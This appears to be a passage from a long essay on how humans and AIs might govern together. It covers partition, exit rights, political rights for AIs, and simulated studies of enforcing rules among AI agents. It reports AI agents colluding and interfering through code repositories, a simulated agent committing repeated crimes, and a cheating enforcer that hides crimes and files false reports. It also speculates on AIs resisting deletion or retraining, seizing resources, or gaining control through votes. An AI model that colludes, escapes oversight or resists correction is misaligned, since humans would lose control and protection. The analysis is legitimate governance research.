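Kinds of mind that can't agree on how to govern together might live apart. Goldstein suggests that humans could voluntarily set up a physical state for AIs in a place such as Antarctica. Any war could then centre on its borders, which would give both sides a recognisable place to stop.

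He also considers two political arrangements, a democratic AI state and AI citizenship in existing democracies. Both rest on the finding that democracies almost never go to war with each other. One common explanation is that voters dislike dying in wars and punish leaders who start them. That explanation might not apply to citizens who can restore themselves from a backup, and an election among a million copies of one model may differ little from a decision by one voter.

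A state of their own would make it easier for AIs to act together, because it would give them a government, a treasury and probably an army. Citizenship in different countries would divide their loyalties. Goldstein hopes that AIs with a strong national identity would side with their country instead of with other AIs. If he is right, citizenship would make a war between humans and AIs less likely, but it would put AIs on both sides of wars between countries.

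Partition has often gone badly among humans. When Britain divided India in 1947, between 12 and 15 million people moved, and estimates of the dead range from 200,000 to 2 million. India and Pakistan have fought several wars since. South Sudan voted to leave Sudan in 2011 and was in a civil war by the end of 2013. Czechoslovakia split peacefully in 1993, but both governments agreed to it and most Czechs and Slovaks already lived apart. In 2000, the political scientist Nicholas Sambanis compared civil wars that ended in partition with others and found that partition did not reliably prevent a new war.

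Self-government inside a shared country is a milder option. In Fontana and colleagues' data, 23% of agreements include it, and only 2% provide for a referendum on independence. Early research by Hartzell and others linked territorial autonomy to stable settlements. *Rethinking models of civil war settlement* repeated the analysis with different data and a stricter test of when a war had ended, and found a much weaker link.

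Digital minds could avoid the journey, the deadliest part of partition, because an AI can move to another continent in the time it takes to send a file. But it can come back just as easily, or leave a copy behind, so humans could infer little from a border about where the AIs were.

A more basic difficulty is that AIs run on computing power and electricity and have little use for land as such. Antarctica has plenty of space and free cooling, but no chip factories or power grid, and a 1991 protocol to the Antarctic Treaty bans mining. An AI state there would have to import almost everything, and humans could cut off its supplies. This dependence might reassure humans, but it would also give the AIs a reason to seize a chip factory.

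The two sides could divide the supply of chips and electricity instead. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 is a precedent. It gave India the use of three rivers and Pakistan the use of three others, and it survived several wars between them before India suspended it in 2025. But a national power supply doesn't come in natural units as rivers do, so a 20% share for AIs would be no more obvious a choice than 30%, and the sides would have to renegotiate whenever technology changed what a unit of electricity could do.

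### Communities that anyone may leave

Robert Nozick proposed a different way to avoid living under another group's rule in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked readers to suppose that anyone can imagine a world into existence, and that its inhabitants can leave and imagine worlds of their own. If you imagined a world in which you were king and took everything your subjects made, they would leave for a similar world without you. A world lasts if none of its members can imagine another that they would prefer and that its other inhabitants would be willing to stay in.

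Nozick's real-world version is a framework of many communities that people join and leave by choice. A community may be communist, monastic or strictly traditional, as long as nobody has to stay. Since no single way of life suits everyone, he thought this framework was the closest thing to a utopia that people with different values could share.

Later writers disagree about how much a central authority should do to make exit possible. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas would tolerate very illiberal communities as long as their members are free to leave, and would not have the state make leaving easier. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin, objecting to this kind of view, argued that a girl whose community has denied her an education can't realistically leave. Scott Alexander's 2014 blog essay imagines an archipelago of communities with a more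 active central government, which keeps the islands from harming each other and makes sure that children know they have alternatives.

Being free to leave a community protects people only if leaving isn't too hard. Suppose life in the best alternative community would be worth 60 to a member, but the hardship of moving would take away 15 of that. The member will stay as long as life at home is worth more than 45, so the home community can treats its members up to 15 worse than its rivals would. If moving took away 50, the member would stay as long as life at home was worth more than 10, so the community could treat its members much worse.

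An AI can travel with almost no effort, but leaving requires control over its own weights and a host willing to run it elsewhere. An AI that sends out a copy of itself hasn't escaped, because the original is still where it was. A right to exit would therefore have to include a right to stop the old community from running the original.

Some minds could never use a right to leave. Bostrom and Shulman describe how an unusually compliant digital mind might be copied until the copies formed an enormous underclass, exploited with their consent. A community could build minds that never wish to leave. It could also imprison or mistreat minds inside a private computer without anyone outside knowing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest an equivalent of child protective services. Its inspectors would need access to every computer able to run a mind, which would leave communities with much less independence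 than Nozick wanted.

Aggressive communities are the other danger. Nozick distinguished people who want to persuade everyone to join their utopia from those who want to force them, and he knew that the second group would never accept his framework. He therefore allowed for a central authority to stop communities from invading each other, settle their disputes and enforce the right to leave. Nobody could leave that authority's jurisdiction. The right to leave also would not stop one community from outgrowing the rest and buying up what the others need, as in the argument about displacement.

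The framework may also fail humans because it lets communities refuse newcomers. In Nozick's account, communities compete for members because members contribute something, but a community run by AIs may see no benefit in taking humans. The freedom to leave would then protect AIs, whom many communities want, much better than humans. Humans could found their own communities only if they still owned a place for them. Space offers more room, and distance would make attacks harder, but settlers would need a great deal of money to get there.

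### Whether AIs should have political rights

One argument for giving AIs a political voice is that it would prevent a revolt. Goldstein compares AIs without rights to an ethnic group ruled by another group, and thinks enslaving AIs would give them a powerful incentive to start a civil war. *Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes that humans respond to signs of conflicting goals by offering AIs legal rights such as self-ownership, although the public would probably dislike the idea at first.

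Another argument is that exclusion would be unjust. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI, Emma, who has a mind much like a human adult's and whose maker forbids her to develop political views in case they annoy customers. This plausibly wrongs her, because she has to live under rules she has no say in. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar go further and don't think an AI has to be conscious to be a person. They start from Rawls's view that citizens are those with a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life. They argue that an AI without feelings could in principle have both, though they believe no current system does. Such an AI would be entitled to a political voice, but not necessarily to the same rights as a human, because its needs and powers would be so different.

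The main objection to giving AIs political rights is that it could permanently transfer control to them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supports exploring some rights for digital people, but warns that others could make a sudden or gradual takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. In the example of 1,000 AIs that double in number every month, humans could still repeal the AIs' right to vote in the ninth month, when there would be 512,000 AIs, but only if fewer than a quarter of humans sided with the AIs. A month later, humans couldn't repeal it even if they were unanimous.

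Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, calls AI personhood "a profoundly bad idea" and reports that one campaign group likens bans on it to the laws that once denied women the vote. The comparison may be fair about the injustice, if some AIs are persons, but it is misleading about the consequences. Votes for women roughly doubled the electorate once, whereas AI voters could become a permanent and growing majority. That would remove the reason Basu gives for selfish citizens to respect elections, which is that they expect to win some.

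Research on human groups gives some support to the fear that AIs would revolt if denied the vote, but it also suggests that humans might revolt if AIs were given it. Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min found in 2010 that ethnic groups were more likely to rebel if they were shut out of central government, and especially if they had recently lost power. AIs without a vote would be shut out, but if giving them the vote made humans a minority in their own countries, humans would be a group that had recently lost power.

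Humans may not be eager to grant it anyway. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave median estimates that 50% of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds, but only 30% would support civil rights beyond that.

It is also unclear whether AIs would rebel for lack of a vote. An AI that wants computing time for its own projects might be content with the contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. An AI that mainly fears deletion might care only about the rules on deletion. Narrow rights like these could address much of their grievance without giving them control of the legislature. For example, AIs might have a fixed number of seats, regardless of how many copies exist, on a commission that reviews decisions to delete or retrain them. Fontana and colleagues' tentative results favour commissions over broader forms of power-sharing.

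Humans could also grant such rights for ten years at a time, so that a mistake would not be permanent. But an AI that expected to lose its rights would have a reason to act before the ten years ended, especially if it was growing stronger.

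## Who enforces the rules and what restrains the enforcer

Vetoes, fixed seats and ten-year rights all need somebody to enforce them. An enforcer strong enough to stop every kind of mind from breaking the rules is also strong enough to break them itself, or to let one kind break them and harm the others. People who think diverging kinds need a common ruler accept this danger for the sake of peace. Yet some governments that command an army obey courts and leave office after losing an election. The political scientist Barry Weingast offered an explanation that doesn't require a stronger enforcer above them.

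### How a ruler divides its subjects

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats limits on government as a coordination problem among citizens. Rulers respect rights if they expect to lose power by violating them, and they lose power only if enough groups of citizens resist at once. The groups therefore have to agree on which acts are violations, and each has to expect the others to resist.

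Cason and Mui (2012) assign payoffs to the model in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. A ruler governs two groups, A and B. If the ruler stays within its limits, it gets 6 and each group gets 8. It can also take 6 from a group, but half of that is wasted, so the ruler gains only 3. A group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. If they do, the ruler gets 0 and each group gets 7.

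If the ruler takes from both groups, each ends up with 2 if it submits and 7 if both resist. But a group that resists alone ends up with 1, so each will resist only if it expects the other to.

The ruler is safer if it divides them. It takes 6 from A, gains 3 by doing so, and passes 1 of that 3 to B, which leaves the ruler with 8, A with 2 and B with 9. Successful resistance would leave B with only 7, so B doesn't resist, and A can't win alone.

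Weingast's solution depends on the game continuing. Suppose everyone expects that once a group has tolerated a breach, the ruler will take from both groups in every later period and neither will resist. B then gets 9 now and 2 in each later period if it tolerates a breach against A, or 7 now and 8 in each later period if it defends A. B does at least as well by defending A if it values each period at least a quarter as much as the one before.

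Cason and Mui point out that the ruler can also use future rewards and punishments, by paying B as long as B cooperates and making B the next victim if it resists. A selfish B that expects this has no reason to help A, because B gets 9 a period from the ruler's favour and would get only 8 from a ruler that respected everyone's rights. B will resist only if it dislikes the ruler's conduct enough to accept a lower payoff and hopes that A would likewise resist on its behalf.

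They tested this on students, who played in threes for about fifty periods. When the players changed partners every period, the rulers broke the limits 92.5% of the time in the later periods. The rate was 67.4% when the same three people stayed together, and 44.3% when the two subjects could also tell each other privately whether they meant to resist. In a version with eight-period games, the share of beneficiaries who resisted rose from 12.8% to 30.2% when the ruler couldn't see which subject had resisted. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui found the same rates of exploitation and resistance when each player was a group instead of an individual.

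Humans and AIs that share an enforcer would have good reason to want to communicate privately with each other, and the enforcer would have good reason to read their messages. Cason and Mui give the example of a Chinese rule requiring microblog users to register under their real names. An AI enforcer could probably read everyone's messages, which no human police force has the staff to do.

### Why unlike minds may be easier to divide

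Different kinds of mind may not recognise each other's injuries. If the enforcer retrained an AI against its will, many humans would regard it as maintenance. If the enforcer let data centres buy up the farmland around a city, AIs might regard it as an ordinary sale. In either case, the other kind would stand aside without a bribe. If the enforcer did need a bribe, a small one might be enough, because it could take land that humans need and give AIs computing time.

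Having more kinds can make it harder for the ruler to divide them, depending on how many it takes to remove the ruler. Suppose there are five kinds, and robbing or bribing each one has the same effect as before.

- If all five have to resist, the ruler can rob four and bribe one. It gains 4 × 3 − 1 = 11.
- If any three are enough, it can rob only two and has to bribe three. It gains 2 × 3 − 3 = 3.
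- If any two are enough, it can rob only one and has to bribe four. It gains 3 − 4 = −1, so division doesn't pay.

The last arrangement protects best against a corrupt enforcer, but it would also let any two kinds remove an honest enforcer that had ruled against them.

### What a written constitution adds

Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast argue in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (2015) that a lasting constitution gives citizens focal points for coordinating resistance to their government. Weingast's example is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the Crown acted against the Whigs with Tory support. When James II then turned on the Tories too, the parties combined to replace him, and the settlement that followed listed acts forbidden to the monarch. A similar list for humans and AIs would work best if it named acts that either kind could recognise, such as cutting off a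 city's electricity or deleting an AI without a court order. A ban on "unfair treatment" would leave each kind to decide whether the other had suffered any.

Jacobi and colleagues also think a constitution should lower the stakes of politics. In the example with two groups, suppose the law protected most of A's goods, so that the ruler could take only 2 instead of 6. Half would go to waste and the bribe to B would use up the rest, so the ruler would gain nothing. In practice, lowering the stakes often means putting some questions beyond the reach of any majority. Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, note that critics have long called such rules anti-democratic. Humans who expected AI voters to outnumber them might find the rules more attractive.

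Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. They argue that democracy survives only if every party able to overturn it has a reason not to. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, think the United States had met this kind of condition by about 1800, except over slavery. The condition doesn't cover anyone too weak to disrupt the system, so a constitution could meet it and still offer nothing to a kind of mind that had lost the power to do so.

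### Groups that police their own

Peace between groups doesn't always require a common enforcer. In 1996 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin asked why neighbouring ethnic groups mostly get along. They estimated that in 36 African countries between 1960 and 1979, ethnic violence broke out in only about one in 2,000 of the cases where it could have. The exact ratio depends on what counts as an opportunity for violence, but the estimate suggests that ethnic violence is rarer than the news makes it seem.

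In Fearon and Laitin's model, people know the reputations of members of their own group but can't tell members of the other group apart, so someone cheated by an outsider can't punish the right individual. They found two ways to keep the peace despite this. One is fear of a spiral, in which a single offence makes the victim's whole group stop cooperating with the offender's whole group. The other is in-group policing, in which the victim's group does nothing because it expects the offender's own group to find and punish the culprit.

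Suppose two groups have 100 members each, everyone earns 10 a period from dealing with the other group, and a cheat makes a single gain of 60. If nobody discounts the future, dealings between the groups have to break down for seven periods before the cheat loses more than the 60. By then all 200 people have lost 70 each, or 14,000 in total. A fine of 70 from the cheat's own group deters cheating equally well and harms only the cheat. The choice of punishment matters only if someone cheats or makes a mistake, because otherwise neither punishment happens. Different kinds of minds will probably misread each other, and if the punishment is a breakdown, each misunderstanding could lead to a loss of 14,000.

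AI systems fit this model well in one respect. A person who loses money to one of a million identical copies can't tell which one did it, but the company that runs them has logs and can switch off or retrain that copy.

The company may lack a motive to police its agents, particularly if the agent's misconduct was profitable. The threat of a spiral, in which customers and other companies refuse to do business with any of its agents until it has dealt with the offender, could supply one. So could a court, by making the company pay for the harm.

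Some evidence suggests that AI makers can correct a fault once somebody finds it. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes a 2026 incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that runs of one model had coordinated and interfered with each other through public code repositories. When Anthropic replayed the incident, that model began the attack 83% of the time, while newer Claude models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. But people had to notice the agents' behaviour first, and a company has less reason to look for faults that harm only outsiders.

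AIs could also police each other without their makers' involvement. Copies would understand one another's reasoning better than humans could, but a copy acting as judge might excuse whatever it would have done itself. If copies care only about a shared goal, one would willingly take the blame for another, so the group would have to penalise all of them. An authority that could discipline every AI could also lead them in a war. Separate policing would also sharpen the division between humans and AIs, contrary to Hanson's advice that they live under the same institutions.

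### Blocking a crime or punishing it

*Guardrails Between Agents*, published in November 2026 by three researchers at CoordX, compares ways of enforcing rules between agents. It reports 79 runs of a simulated town based on Emergence World, where nobody enforced the laws. Each run had ten agents and lasted two or three simulated days. All the agents used the same Grok model, because the Grok town had been the most violent of the original Emergence World towns.

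In some runs, a program checked every action beforehand and blocked punching, intimidation, theft and arson. In others, agents could report a crime afterwards, and the offender was penalized if the report was proven. Agents could prove a report either through witnesses, with a success rate taken from New South Wales police statistics, or through a record in which every action carried the digital signature of the agent who took it.

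The second of the four studies ran each method five times. The agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement, 267 with penalties and witnesses, 260 with penalties and the signed record, and none when the program blocked crimes. Signing every action without acting on the record made no clear difference to the number of crimes.

This was hardly a fair test of punishment, since victims had to walk to a police station to report a crime and seldom did. The third study let agents report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of all crimes. The record proved 92% of reports, while witnesses proved 42%. There were 118 crimes in total with the record and 154 without it.

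One agent, Anchor, whose profile included an instruction to create conflict, committed 86% of these crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Penalised agents typically committed their next crime within about an hour of simulated time. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

Crime in this town gained offenders more influence than it lost them on average, so a perfectly rational criminal would have carried on just as Anchor did. Anchor's behavior therefore doesn't show that penalties can't deter AI agents. Intimidating someone earned 80 points of influence, and a proven report took 210 from the offender. With a third of crimes reported, the average penalty per crime was about 69 points with the record and 34 with witnesses. To make intimidation a net loss, the penalty for a proven report would have had to exceed about 240 points with the record or 500 with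 witnesses.

A larger penalty might still not have deterred Anchor, which was supposed to create conflict and treated a report as more of it. The other nine agents responded more to the record, committing 11 crimes with it and 28 without it. But when there was a record, their instructions also told them that proof was certain, and that statement alone may have made the difference. In another simulation that the paper cites, agents offended less when they expected a harsher punishment, but in a simulated market with 18 agents, guaranteeing both sides of each trade worked better than penalties or a court.

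Blocking has weaknesses that the zeros don't reflect. The program could check which tool an agent was using but not whether a message was misleading, so agents could still lie, insult each other and plot. In a run that allowed a limited amount of intimidation, the agents used up their allowance and turned to punching. In another, the program stopped every crime, but seven of the ten agents still died because they ran out of energy. The researchers also didn't measure how much useful activity such rules would prevent.

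Outside a simulation, a bank can refuse a payment and a data centre can refuse a job. But many actions, such as firing a missile, never pass through a checkpoint, so a record can't be used to block them.

Blocking can also remove a check on the ruler. In Weingast's model, the groups restrain the ruler by resisting, usually in ways the ruler has declared illegal. If a program must approve every action in advance, whoever controls the program can make that resistance impossible. When rules are enforced by punishment, the groups can still resist and argue afterward about whether they were justified.

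### When the enforcer cheats

The last CoordX study dealt with a dishonest enforcer. The researchers divided the ten agents among three organisations and put Anchor in Org C. In half of the twenty runs, Org C hosted the platform. It blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In the other half, each organisation checked the signed record for itself. An agent's action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it, and a report succeeded only if both organisations other than the accused's found the crime in the record.

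Org C cheated in half the runs of each type by letting its own agents' crimes through, trying to hide them and filing false reports against the others.

| Who checked the rules | Crimes | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Org C, honest | 0 | None filed |
| Org C, cheating | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Every organisation, all honest | 0 | None filed |
| Every organisation, Org C cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

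The cheating host also rejected all 42 complaints that agents filed against it. Fifteen came from Org C's own agents, who were the victims of 39 of the 71 crimes. In-group policing fails in this way when members are willing to report an offender but their leaders profit from the offence or don't care about it.

These results mostly follow from the design. The researchers wrote the cheats as fixed scripts and expected the outcomes in the table before the runs began, so the study shows that the system worked as designed. An honest central host did just as well as the shared record, so the record is best seen as insurance against a dishonest one.

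The victims' behaviour was less predictable. Agents from the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, but the host upheld none of them. They didn't retaliate, and nobody proposed removing any of Org C's agents. They failed to coordinate as Weingast's model requires, but they had only two simulated days to do so, and they had been told in their instructions that the platform blocked crimes and verified reports.

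Every CoordX result comes from one model, one dominant offender and three to five runs per condition. The agents could not attack the record itself. The researchers also had a stake in the outcome, because two of them designed the protocol behind the record and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it, but they registered their plans in advance and published all their data.

### One enforcer or several

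A rule that every other organisation must approve an action lets a single honest organisation stop a crime. It would also let a single hostile organisation block everything its rivals tried to do, a form of cheating that the study left out. If two of the three organisations lied together, they could convict the third's agents of crimes that never happened. The missing signatures would prove the lie to anyone who checked, but somebody would still have to act on the proof. Sharing the record makes it easier to agree on who did what, but doesn't stop an organisation from accepting a share of the proceeds of a crime.

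Requiring more checkers to approve each action makes corruption harder but wrongful refusals more common. Suppose each checker independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt and wrongly refuses 1% of honest actions. With one checker, a crime has a 10% chance of getting through. With two, that chance falls to 1%, but wrongful refusals rise to about 2%. With ten, crimes almost never get through, but the checkers refuse nearly 10% of honest actions.

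This calculation assumes that the checkers fail independently. Ten copies of one model might share a flaw, and then they would protect little better than one copy. Checkers of different kinds are less likely to fail together, so even the strongest kind has a practical reason to want the others involved.

Humans could take part in such checking without understanding the AIs involved. CoordX allows only rules that a simple program can always check, so a person could write or inspect the program and let it run at the agents' speed. Humans would still depend on the computer that ran it.

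It may make sense to block some acts in advance and punish others afterwards. Several independent checkers could block the few acts that are easy to recognise in advance and impossible to undo, such as an order that would shut down a power grid. Penalties suit fraud, broken contracts and most other offences, where the facts come out later and somebody has to interpret them. Hadfield and Weingast's argument for one final judge is strong for these offences, because people can't punish together if they have heard opposite verdicts. The list of blocked acts should probably be short, because each kind of mind will want a veto over changes to it.

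### Mixed models and shifting power

Lee and colleagues argue that no existing system is a full society of AI agents, and that researchers should treat governance as an adjustable setting. They also warn that overly strict rules can suppress the behaviour under study, as when blocking suppressed crime in the CoordX town.

Repeating the CoordX studies with several models and several offenders would show whether penalties fail in general or only with agents like Anchor. Raising the penalty until agents no longer gained from offending would also help. If they still offended at the same rate, the case that punishment can't replace blocking would be much stronger.

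None of the four studies let the enforcer buy support. Researchers could have AI agents play Cason and Mui's game, with the two subjects running on the same model in some groups and on different models in others. If subjects on different models resisted together less often, unlike minds would be easier to divide. Letting the subjects message each other privately could then help identify the cause. If the gap closed, they had probably been unsure of each other's intentions. If it remained, they may have disagreed about whether the ruler had done anything wrong.

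The most informative change to the CoordX simulation would be to let one organisation gain strength, slowly in some runs and suddenly in others, until it could act alone. In the runs in which every organisation checked the record, Org C could never act without the others' approval, because the simulation itself enforced that rule. In reality, a growing company or a growing population of AIs might one day own enough computers, factories and weapons to ignore the record. The new runs would show whether the stronger organisation kept submitting to the checks, and whether the others attacked it before it was strong enough to stop submitting.
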